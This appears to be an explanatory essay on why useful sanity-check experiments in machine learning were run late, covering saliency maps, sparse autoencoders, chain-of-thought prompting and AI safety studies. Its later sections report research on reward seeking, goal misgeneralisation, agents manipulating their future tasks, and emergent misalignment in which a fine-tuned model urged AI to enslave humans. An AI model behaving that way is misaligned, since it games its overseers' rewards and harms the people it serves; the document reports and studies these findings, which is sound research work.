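They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest unchanged. In a second test they trained a network on shuffled labels, as Zhang and colleagues had done, and compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

Some maps barely changed when random weights replaced the trained ones. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, among the methods that failed this test. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that looks the same for both networks cannot show what the trained one learned. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) compares such maps to the output of an edge detector, which traces the outline of a dog without any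 information about how the network recognised it.

One weakness of the test is that its result depends on the images used, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found. When the researchers put several objects in one image and trained the network to classify only one of them, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a clearly different map for a random network. A method that fails the test on one data set therefore doesn't necessarily fail on others. But someone using these maps on ordinary photographs still could not rely on them to show whether the network had learned anything.

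The test has since become fairly routine. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* introduces a new kind of image model and runs the test on the model's maps.

### A tool for finding concepts in language models

Researchers who study language models took longer to apply the same check to one of their own most popular tools. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers. A single number in the list seldom stands for a single concept, apparently because the model stores more concepts than the list has places. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. In a common version, training minimises

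‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x is the original list, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, z records how strongly each feature is active, and λ sets the penalty for using many features. The hope is that each feature matches one concept, such as legal language or the Golden Gate Bridge. Usually another language model writes a label for each feature, and researchers score the label by how well it predicts where the feature will be active.

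Researchers found in 2023 that this seemed to work on small language models. By the end of 2024, teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had applied it to much larger ones.

#### Random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. In the larger models, features from the random copies often got label scores close to those of features from the real models. Features scored near chance in a control where each word got a new random representation every time it appeared, so the scoring itself was working.

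A random network still passes on information about which words are in the text, so an SAE can pick out features that respond to a single word, and these are easy to label. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained models, but not in the random copies. The trained models therefore contained something more, but the usual scores did not show it.

Anthropic researchers had run a similar check on a one-layer model in 2023, and the scores did distinguish the trained model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap in their smallest models. The early positive result on such a small model probably made the check seem less urgent as models grew.

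#### Simple baselines

A second test, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), compared SAEs with easier ways of doing the same jobs, using 500 concepts and two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. Each method had to detect each concept in text and steer the model into writing about it. Another language model rated the steered answers on fluency, relevance and use of the concept, and these ratings were combined into a score from 0 to 2.

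| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, with features chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

"Difference in means" is one of the simplest such methods. The researcher averages the model's internal numbers over texts that contain the concept, averages them over texts that do not, and subtracts. It needed 144 example texts per concept, which cost less than a cent to generate. The researcher must know in advance which concept to look for, whereas an SAE can find concepts nobody had thought of.

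The last two rows suggest that much of the detection failure came from bad labels. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, detection improved greatly, though steering did not.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defended SAEs. They labelled features using question tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. With these features, SAEs steered nearly as well as LoRA but still not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting slightly unfair, since developers train these models to follow prompts. But their comparison with LoRA is also flawed, because the LoRA score came from Wu and colleagues' concepts rather than the new labels. Prompting did better on the new, simpler labels than on the old ones, so LoRA might have too. The results show that some well-chosen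 features work, but not that SAEs work in general.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known features so they could count how many a sparse autoencoder (SAE) found. In their more realistic setting, four types of SAE each accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

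They then trained SAEs on real language models while keeping part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model, against 0.72. However, one version let each feature's direction turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space with over two thousand dimensions. Calling this version "random" therefore overstates how constrained it was. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one chip.

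### One added sentence

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in mid-2020, was poor at arithmetic word problems. Researchers usually tried to help such models by putting solved examples in the prompt. In January 2022, a team at Google showed that examples with written-out reasoning helped a great deal. Kojima and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step" before the answer. The model wrote out its reasoning, and they used a second prompt to get the final answer.

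Accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on one set of arithmetic problems and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on a harder set of school mathematics problems. Writing out the steps helps because the model predicts each token from all the text before it, so it can use intermediate results it has already written down.

Anyone with access to GPT-3 could have tried this for a few dollars. But the test was not decisive beforehand, because one could add countless sentences to a prompt, and nobody would have cared if this one had made no difference. The test of magnesium diboride was similar in that respect. The paper that introduced GPT-3 was called *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, meaning that they learn from a few examples in the prompt, and this title may also have drawn attention away from what they could do with none.

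The trick is now mostly out of use. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) notes that developers often build this kind of reasoning into a model through further training.

### How long the delays were

| Test | Earliest fair start | Published | Delay | Why it may have been shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 2012, when large networks began to dominate image recognition | 2016 | About 4 years | Theorists took up the puzzle in earnest only around 2014 |
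| Random weights and saliency maps | 2014, with guided backpropagation | 2018 | About 4 years | Few people may have relied on the maps at first |
| Random weights and SAEs | Autumn 2023 | January 2025 | About 15 months | Researchers had already run the check on smaller or more specialised models |
| "Let's think step by step" | Mid-2020, with GPT-3 | May 2022 | Up to 2 years | The largest gains came from a version of GPT-3 released in 2022 |

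These delays are short compared with those for bacterial sex or magnesium diboride, but long relative to the work involved. Fifteen months is about 900 times the 12 hours that Korznikov and colleagues needed to train one SAE. Researchers also need time to design a study and write it up, but for tests like these that takes months at most.

The four cases are weak evidence of how often an untested method would fail. They are well known because their results were surprising. If guided backpropagation had passed in 2018, few people would remember the test.

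### What reviewers reward

Machine learning researchers build their careers largely on papers at a few big conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). With about three in four papers rejected, researchers have good reason to submit what reviewers like, usually a new method that beats the old ones. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, an announcement about reproducibility studies, acknowledges that the field's usual standard of novelty does not easily reward work that only checks earlier results.

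*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which calls for a "Refutations and Critiques" track at conferences, describes a 2024 paper that claimed a new training method beat a widely used one, but had compared it with a badly tuned version of the old method. The researcher who discovered this described it only on Twitter, because he thought the field would not value a paper about it. *Position* also describes a published critique that got 2 per cent as many citations as the famous paper it criticised. Reviewers tend to find a critique dull if they never cared about the criticised work, and may oppose it if they helped write that work.

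Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is anecdote, and some of their examples show that reviewers do not reject every surprising check. A 2021 study won an award after it re-examined more than 16 prominent papers on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and found that many of the claimed improvements were not real. All four of the tests above also became well known.

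Researchers get little credit for a check that finds nothing wrong, as with other null results, and this discourages them from checking. The 2023 comparison of trained and random one-layer models was a small part of a much larger paper, and a separate paper reporting only that the method had passed would have been hard to publish. This explanation fits the delay for SAEs reasonably well. It explains less about random labels, where a belief about what networks could memorise seems to have mattered more.

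### What conferences have changed

Under Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal, reviewers would judge critiques by criteria specific to critiques, the criticised paper's authors could reply, and the conference would link each accepted critique to the original paper. As a precedent, they cite the separate track for data sets and benchmarks that NeurIPS created in 2021 because researchers had too little incentive to work on them.

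The paper proposing a refutations track also answers three objections. The first is that important refutations get published anyway, but the paper argues that they face more resistance than other papers. The second is that critics might use the track for petty or personal attacks, so reviewers would have to insist on substantial points. The third is that refutations can be wrong. The researchers who criticised one defence against manipulated images later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims.

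NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 track for position papers. It has since adopted parts of the idea, but not the proposed track. For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) lets authors submit a main-track paper as "Negative Results" and gives Zhang and colleagues' random-label study as an example. It also renamed the data-set track "Evaluations & Datasets" and now invites audits and critical analyses there, which need not introduce a new model or outperform earlier work.

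NeurIPS tells reviewers that a negative result must be surprising and "run counter to a popularly held understanding". This rule rewards tests that overturn a belief but not tests that confirm one, a problem that Registered Reports avoid.

NeurIPS's new track for reproducibility studies comes closer to solving this problem. It grew out of a yearly challenge that began in 2018, and it gives equal weight to confirmations and failures. Authors must first get their paper accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment. The first papers are due to be presented in Sydney in December 2026.

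Checking published claims has also become much cheaper. In July and August 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, invited people to use AI coding agents to reproduce papers from ICML, another large conference. The organisers offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit (ICML 2026 Agent Repro, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026). Participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days, according to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. Automated judges verified at least one claim in 51 per cent of the papers and found at least one false or disputed claim in 23 per cent. Some of those disputes may come from small-scale tests or missing code rather than errors in the papers.

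Reproduction would not have caught the problem with SAEs, however, because anyone who repeated the early experiments would probably have got the same high scores. The missing experiment was a comparison with a random model, and someone who is only checking a paper's own claims has no reason to add one.

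## Which AI safety experiments were proposed years before anyone ran them?

AI safety researchers often publish ideas for experiments they would like someone else to run. The record is good enough to trace two of these from proposal to result. One tested whether an agent can learn the wrong goal and pursue it skilfully. The other tested whether a language model behaves worse after training on a lot of text about AIs that behave badly.

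### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a program scores what an agent does, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The developer chooses this score, called the reward, but does not directly choose the goal the agent learns. If two goals earned the same reward throughout training, the agent may have learned either one, and nobody can tell which until they conflict. Goal misgeneralisation happens when a trained agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Safety researchers worry about this more than about ordinary failure, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do real damage, while a confused agent usually achieves little.

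In or shortly before the first week of September 2019, Evan Hubinger published five proposals in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, which he wrote while doing research at OpenAI. "Inner alignment" here means that a model really pursues the objective its developers trained it on. He told readers that they did not need his permission to take on any of the five. On 23 September he published a fuller plan for the experiment he most wanted:

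1. Train an agent to reach the end of small mazes, with a green arrow always marking the end.
2. Put the agent in larger mazes where the arrow is somewhere else.
3. Watch whether it gets lost, finds the end of the maze or goes to the arrow.

Only an agent that skilfully finds its way to the arrow has misgeneralised its goal.

Hubinger saw two obstacles. The first was finding a suitable environment, which he expected to take up much of the project. It had to offer several goals that were nearly indistinguishable in training, but few enough for researchers to recognise which one the agent had learned. It also had to be natural enough that nobody would dismiss the result as a trick. He suggested a physics simulation, Minecraft or a simple grid. The second obstacle was the network's architecture. He thought an agent needed to search internally, comparing possible plans against an objective, before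 it had a goal that could go wrong, and he was not sure that existing networks did this.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, had written a similar proposal. He thought internal search was unnecessary, because an agent could learn rules of thumb that still worked in new places. But he wanted a much more realistic environment, such as Minecraft, to convince machine learning researchers. He didn't plan to work on it soon and invited others to, as long as they told him so that they wouldn't duplicate work. Matthew Barnett proposed another environment that year, a maze in which the agent needs keys to open chests.

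#### Moving the coin

A suitable game, CoinRun, had been public since December 2018, when *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* introduced it. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others to see whether it has merely memorised the training levels. But the coin was at the far right in the test levels too, so an agent that had learned to go to the coin would have scored the same as one that had just learned to go right.

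In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on the ordinary game and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and jumped over the obstacles, but they usually ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The agents used plain networks, trained with a standard method, and had no special search component.

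The problem is hard to see from the share of coins collected. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the altered levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin is often in an agent's path. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

Placing the coin at a random position in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the failure much rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which Shah co-wrote, also reproduced the result. Its agents learned to find a coin anywhere in the level after training with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level.

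Langosco and colleagues also ran a version of Hubinger's maze, with a mouse as the agent and cheese always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. In Barnett's maze, agents trained where keys were scarce kept collecting keys they did not need.

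CoinRun is close to a case Hubinger had warned about. If two goals earn exactly the same reward in training, it is not very surprising when an agent learns the wrong one. The maze experiment gave stronger evidence. The researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, so going to the corner no longer always worked, but agents still relied on the location until the region was quite large.

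#### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

Hubinger's list had also asked whether researchers could definitively separate a failure of goals from a failure of ability. Langosco and colleagues proposed a test that compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agt(τ) = Σ over goals R of p(τ | R) × p(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ over fixed rules d of p(τ | d) × p(d)

Here p_agt is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over every goal it might have, and p_dev is the probability of the same path if the agent is following a rule with no goal behind it. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and p_agt is larger than p_dev.

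One test in a small grid compared two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent had a goal and one in which it did not. For an agent that went to the place where its goal used to be, −log p was 14.1 with a goal and 30 without one, so the path was about eight million times as likely if the agent had a goal. An agent that got stuck when its starting point moved had only a 7 per cent probability of pursuing a goal. The method is hard to use outside small grids because it requires a sensible list of possible goals and a lot of computation.

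#### What held it up

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | CoinRun becomes public |
| Early September 2019 | Hubinger publishes five proposals |
| 23 September 2019 | He publishes the maze plan |
| December 2019 | Procgen, a collection of games that includes CoinRun and a maze, becomes public |
| May 2021 | Langosco and colleagues publish their results |
| 2022 | The paper appears at ICML, and *Goal Misgeneralization* reproduces the CoinRun result |

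The delay was about 20 months counting from Hubinger's list, or 17 counting from Procgen's release if the experiment needed it. That is short compared with the delays in biology, but the main change to the game was moving the coin. Researchers had published a trained CoinRun agent in 2020, and when Langosco's team put it in the altered levels, it ignored the coin too. For some months, then, anyone could have found the effect without training a network.

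Neither money nor skill was the obstacle. The work came out of AI Safety Camp, which brings volunteers together online for a few months, and had modest support from the camp and the funder Open Philanthropy. Many students could train agents on these games. The belief that the answer was already known probably contributed somewhat to the delay. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post of 23 June, the team acknowledged that the problem might already seem obvious to safety researchers, but they wanted to convince everyone else.

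A better explanation is that the proposers asked for more than the test needed. Hubinger wanted a network that searched and Shah wanted a realistic world, but Langosco and colleagues used a simple game and an ordinary network. Because of this choice, their work did not settle whether ordinary networks learn to search, as Hubinger had thought they might. They explain that it does not show "mesa-optimisation", in which a network learns a search procedure of its own.

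Hubinger and Shah had also both publicly left the work to others, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Koch and Langosco each independently thought of demonstrating the failure, so the idea was not obscure. Their co-author Lee Sharkey then suggested the games and thought of the CoinRun version. Hubinger and Shah both advised the team once it existed, so their proposals probably helped.

### What happened to Hubinger's other proposals

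The CoinRun experiment matches the list's "objective unidentifiability" item. Researchers have since run one of the other four experiments fairly fully and tested a related version of another. It is less clear whether anyone has run the remaining two.

#### Rewards that carry over

Reinforcement learning usually divides an agent's experience into episodes, such as single games, and trains the agent to do well within each one. Hubinger proposed giving an agent a way to raise its reward in the next episode and measuring whether it did so. He also suggested repeating the test with population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best.

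Krueger, Maharaj and Leike ran a very similar experiment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), a year after the list. In their simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the intended answer is always (0, 0). But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next turn. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now and reduces it on the next turn by σ², the first number's usual variance. Manipulating the task therefore lowers the total error if σ² is greater than 0.25.

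Ordinary training corrects only the current error, so programs trained that way gave the intended answer. Under population-based training, many programs learned to manipulate the task. A program that had made its future task easier looked better than its rivals, so the training process copied it. A second test, in which an agent played the prisoner's dilemma against its past self, gave similar results.

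Krueger and colleagues also tried repeatedly moving learners between copies of the environment, as a remedy, so that none benefited from its own manipulation. This worked in the two small tests but not in a simulated news recommender. They did not test Hubinger's extension, in which the agent gets enough information to work out the manipulation by planning.

#### Showing the agent its reward

Another proposal was to let an agent see its reward during training, then change the displayed reward at test time. An agent that had learned to pursue the displayed number would change its behaviour, while one that had learned the task would not.

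The closest tests came years later and used language models. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* gave versions of OpenAI's o3 a simple instruction about which number to output, along with a stray field hinting that the grader rewarded a different answer. Versions from later in reinforcement learning followed the hint more often when the field had a name like "score" or "grade", but not when it was called "cost" or "loss". The latest version sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt warned that a person would review its reasoning. Someone had already described an informal test in a forum comment on an earlier essay. They promised ChatGPT a reward if most of ten coin flips came up heads, and it still reported heads and tails about equally often.

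A model may not believe a hint in its prompt, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what the model believed through training:

1. They wrote documents in which graders reward one coding style, f, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
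3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

grader gap = rate of f in the first copy − rate of f in the second

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader against the company's leadership. The gap grew during o3's reinforcement learning. As a check, the researchers measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tasks. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

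This answers much of what Hubinger wanted to know, nearly seven years after he asked. It differs slightly from his experiment, because his agent would have seen its actual reward throughout training. His version could have used a small agent in a simple game, so the lack of large language models at the time does not explain why his design attracted so little attention.

#### Two harder to trace

Hubinger also suggested having a language model act in an environment, then inferring from its behaviour what objective it seemed to pursue and how coherent that objective was. As an easy start, he asked whether GPT-2 could play chess. Language models now use tools and complete programming tasks, which shows that they can act in an environment, but studies of whether they state consistent preferences only partly measure how coherent their objectives are.

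The last proposal was for an agent that predicts its own rewards. Researchers would look for inputs where the predictions disagreed most, train on those, and check whether the learned objective moved closer to the real one. It is unclear whether anyone has run this exact design. It is harder to explain to an outsider than the experiment where a character runs past a coin, which may be part of the reason it is little known.

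### Do stories about bad AI make AI behave badly?

Language models learn from internet text, including science fiction about murderous computers and technical papers about how AI might deceive people. Developers then instruct the trained model to act as an AI assistant. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that training on text about misbehaving AIs makes models misbehave, because they learn that AIs behave this way.

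Safety researchers discussed removing such text before they had clearly stated this hypothesis. In one forum exchange, a participant said that choosing which alignment writing to include in the training data was "a very small lever". He argued that an AI capable of taking over the world could think of the dangerous ideas itself, and that a small amount of text would not change strong motives. Someone replied that the text might matter more at an intermediate stage, when a model was clever enough to interfere with its own training but not to foresee the consequences. Nobody in the exchange proposed an experiment to test either view.

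*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, an essay that was online by May 2024, took the opposite view of how much removal would help. It called removal "incredibly low hanging fruit" and recommended leaving out the main alignment forums and machine learning papers, because a misaligned model could use them to learn how its developers would test it. This mechanism differs from self-fulfilment, which depends on what a model expects an AI to be like. The essay also argued for removing the material without testing the effect first, because the downside was small and the possible benefit large.

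In March 2025, Alex Turner published an essay that set out the self-fulfilling hypothesis and listed experiments he wanted to see. He proposed that researchers first build a data set to measure the effect in existing models, then compare remedies on a small scale. If the results were promising, he wanted a company to try the remedies on a large model. A reader suggested starting with a simpler experiment: fine-tune a small model on gloomy documents about AI and see whether it became more misaligned. Turner thought quite similar evidence already existed, because Anthropic researchers had found that training a model on documents about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) made the model reward hack more. He was more interested in what happens when such text is scattered through pretraining.

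#### Would post-training wash it out?

Some researchers doubted that the effect would survive post-training. In a 2025 forum discussion, one of them imagined a model with only two possible characters, one good and one bad. Text about misaligned AI might shift the balance between them by a couple of bits, he suggested, while post-training would apply far more pressure. One bit doubles the odds, so two bits multiply them by four. The argument resembles Bayes' rule:

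odds after post-training = odds before × (chance that the good character gives the rewarded answers ÷ chance that the bad one does)

If the bad character would give the rewarded answers only one time in a million, post-training favours the good one by a factor of a million, and a factor of four hardly matters. But other people in the discussion pointed out that a deceptive character might behave well throughout training. Both characters would then be equally likely to give the rewarded answers, and post-training would leave the odds from pretraining unchanged. One participant also doubted that real training follows Bayes' rule closely enough for either conclusion. Researchers could measure the disputed quantity, at least roughly, by training models on different text and giving them identical post-training.

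#### Four models that read different things

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this in a paper that first appeared in January 2026, and call it the first controlled study of the hypothesis. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each:

- The unfiltered version read ordinary web text.
- For the filtered version, they removed most documents about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. This affected about 9 per cent of the pretraining data.
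- The third version read ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs chose a misaligned action. These made up about 1 per cent of its training data.
- The fourth read the same amount of invented text in which AIs faced similar situations and chose well.

The invented documents included news articles, research papers and film plots. Other language models wrote them, based on 2,671 test questions that drew on articles about AI safety. Each question described a situation and offered the model two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The researchers generated no documents for another 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook, so they could check whether the effect extended beyond the situations in the training text.

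| Version | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Added misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence for harm from bad examples is weaker. They raised the share of misaligned choices by six points on questions that the documents closely matched, and not at all on the others. The rise was 20 points in an earlier draft that the team posted for comment, which used less invented text. After post-training, the version with added bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. However, bad examples added only late in training had a lasting effect.

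Training on filtered data is the most direct test of whether existing writing about AI does harm, and the filtered model did behave better. But its training data contained very little about AI of any kind. Tice and colleagues suggest that the model had probably not learned the considerations that make misaligned actions attractive, which is different from being inclined to behave well.

The difference remained after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered one. However, the post-training was simpler than at large companies and included none of the reinforcement learning they use to teach reasoning. The team could also afford only one run of each version, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

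#### A much cheaper version

Each full run took about 20,000 H100 hours, or $40,000 at $2 an hour. Four runs would cost $160,000, though the team could reuse an existing model for most of the unfiltered version.

Much of this expense was unnecessary. Adding the good examples only during midtraining gave most of the benefit. The team also tried adding them after midtraining, in a final stage of just one billion tokens, half of them synthetic. After post-training, these models made misaligned choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for models trained on good examples throughout.

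If cost is proportional to the number of tokens, midtraining takes about an eleventh of a full run, or roughly 1,800 H100 hours and $3,600. The final stage takes about 36 H100 hours, which cost less than $100. Writing the documents and post-training the models would add to the cost, but a small research group could afford it. Suitable starting models had been available since 2023, when Meta released Llama 2, which often performs about as well as Tice and colleagues' models.

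Nobody could be sure beforehand that the cheap version would work so well, and a null result would have left open whether training on the text throughout has a stronger effect than adding it only at the end. A positive result would still have been informative and made the full runs easier to justify.

#### The effect on a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents, about 340 million tokens, another on the same number of bad ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. They left out safety training, which might have hidden a difference between the copies.

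On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models came out in the expected order, but closer together than in the original study. The difference mostly disappeared in more realistic tests:

- In conversations, the models that had read good and bad documents usually scored about the same, and at least as well as the one that had read neither. On a benchmark of concern for human well-being, the bad documents gave the better result. The good documents did better in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone.
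- In tasks where the model acts as an agent, such as programming problems that it can pass only by cheating, the three had similar average scores.

These results count against the idea that a model simply copies the AIs it reads about. The researchers suggest that any text about alignment failures may make the subject more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. They also suggest that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that the effect of good examples might last better if the model read them earlier in training. The experiment tested one set of documents at one stage, so it does not rule out the wider hypothesis, but it does give developers good reason to reconsider any plan to rely on these particular documents.

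#### How late was it?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Llama 2 gives researchers a capable open model to train further |
| By May 2024 | An essay argues for removing alignment texts from training data |
| March 2025 | Turner lists the experiments he wants |
| January 2026 | Tice and colleagues publish their study, and revise it in February |
| March 2026 | OpenAI publishes its test |

The delay was ten months if counted from Turner's list, which is very short for a project that had to pretrain several models. It was longer if someone could have stated the question sooner. Tice and colleagues credit several essays with inspiring the work, the oldest from 2022, so a test on an open model was arguably possible from 2023. That would make the delay between two and three years, but the people discussing training data at the time were mostly worried about something else.

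Money and skill were more serious obstacles here than for CoinRun. Tice and colleagues relied on donated computing, including time at a supercomputing centre in Bristol. They also say that free software and data from groups such as EleutherAI and Hugging Face had made pretraining research much more accessible, and that the paper would not exist without them. A similar team might have struggled to do the full experiment in 2022.

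Those obstacles do not explain why nobody ran the cheap version on an open model. The best-documented reason is that people thought they could judge the size of the effect without measuring it. Some thought it was too small to bother with, and the essay on removing texts described removal as cheap enough to do without testing it first.

There is less evidence that everyone was waiting for someone else to act. Turner left the work to others, and he reserved the last stage for a company because few people outside one can train a large model. But a small team took up the question within months, and OpenAI published its own result only about two months after Tice and colleagues released their documents and test questions.

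## Which AI safety experiments did nobody think of until a chance finding?

Hubinger and Turner described the experiments they wanted before anyone ran them. Nobody seems to have done that for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow bad task starts to misbehave in many unrelated ways. Researchers came across it in late 2024 while studying something else. Two more surprises about fine-tuning, subliminal learning and inoculation prompting, followed in 2025, and all three experiments were cheap.

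### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The team first reported emergent misalignment in February 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe the main experiment:

1. They took 6,000 requests for help with simple programs and paired each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. In one example, a program that copies a file also lets every user of the computer alter the copy.
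2. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on these examples.
3. They repeatedly asked it eight questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.
4. An ordinary copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the researchers left out incoherent ones.

The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as it was trained to do. On eight unrelated questions that the team had selected, it also gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis and suggested that a bored user try expired medicine. On a larger set of questions, the rate of misaligned answers was 5.9 per cent, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

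Three comparison models helped to isolate the cause:

- One learned from the same requests with secure answers. It showed no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it.
- Another learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class. It showed almost none, so the code alone was not the cause either.
- A third learned to comply with harmful requests. It complied, but seldom gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests.

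The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions. Evans (2025), who supervised the project, offers a tentative explanation in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*. A helpful assistant would be unlikely to slip a flaw into a beginner's program, but a malicious one might well do so, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. It could instead learn to be malicious only about code, but none of the examples rewards good behaviour elsewhere, so nothing prevents the broader change.

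### A failed experiment, tried again

The team had been studying whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. They had fine-tuned a model to prefer gambles, without using words like "risk" in the training data, and it described itself as "bold". They also wanted to know whether a model trained to write insecure code could identify its code as insecure.

Jan Betley writes in *finding emergent misalignment* that OpenAI's automatic check then rejected the training data, so the team added the insecure-code experiment to a backlog of failed ones. The team submitted their paper to a conference at the start of October 2024 and could have published it soon afterwards, but decided to strengthen it with more experiments. After a month on other work, Betley returned to the insecure code, and this time a version of the data passed the check.

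The model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100. Betley also asked it to rate its alignment with human values, though the experiment was about code and he doesn't know why he asked. It gave itself 40. His wife and co-author, Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, which it refused. They then asked for its thoughts about humans and AIs, and after some attempts it gave a clearly misaligned answer.

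They could easily have missed it. With 2,000 examples the effect is very weak. The final wording of the question about humans and AIs gets a misaligned answer only about 5 per cent of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to predict the result, and the researchers did not expect it. Evans told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted it. He called the survey "little", but it is useful because it was done before publication, and people who already know a result tend to think they would have predicted it.

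### How early could someone have found it?

*Open problems in emergent misalignment*, the team's list of follow-up ideas, gives the cost of each GPT-4o training run as about $32. Identical runs produce different amounts of misalignment, so a careful researcher would repeat them. Training the insecure-code model and the three comparison models five times each would cost about $640.

The delay was 18 months, counting from August 2023, when OpenAI first offered fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo. This older chat model also shows the effect, though less often than GPT-4o. The team adapted their coding data from a January 2024 paper, but someone could have used a language model to write similar examples sooner. The effect is much clearer in GPT-4o, which became available for fine-tuning only in August 2024, and Betley noticed it within about four months.

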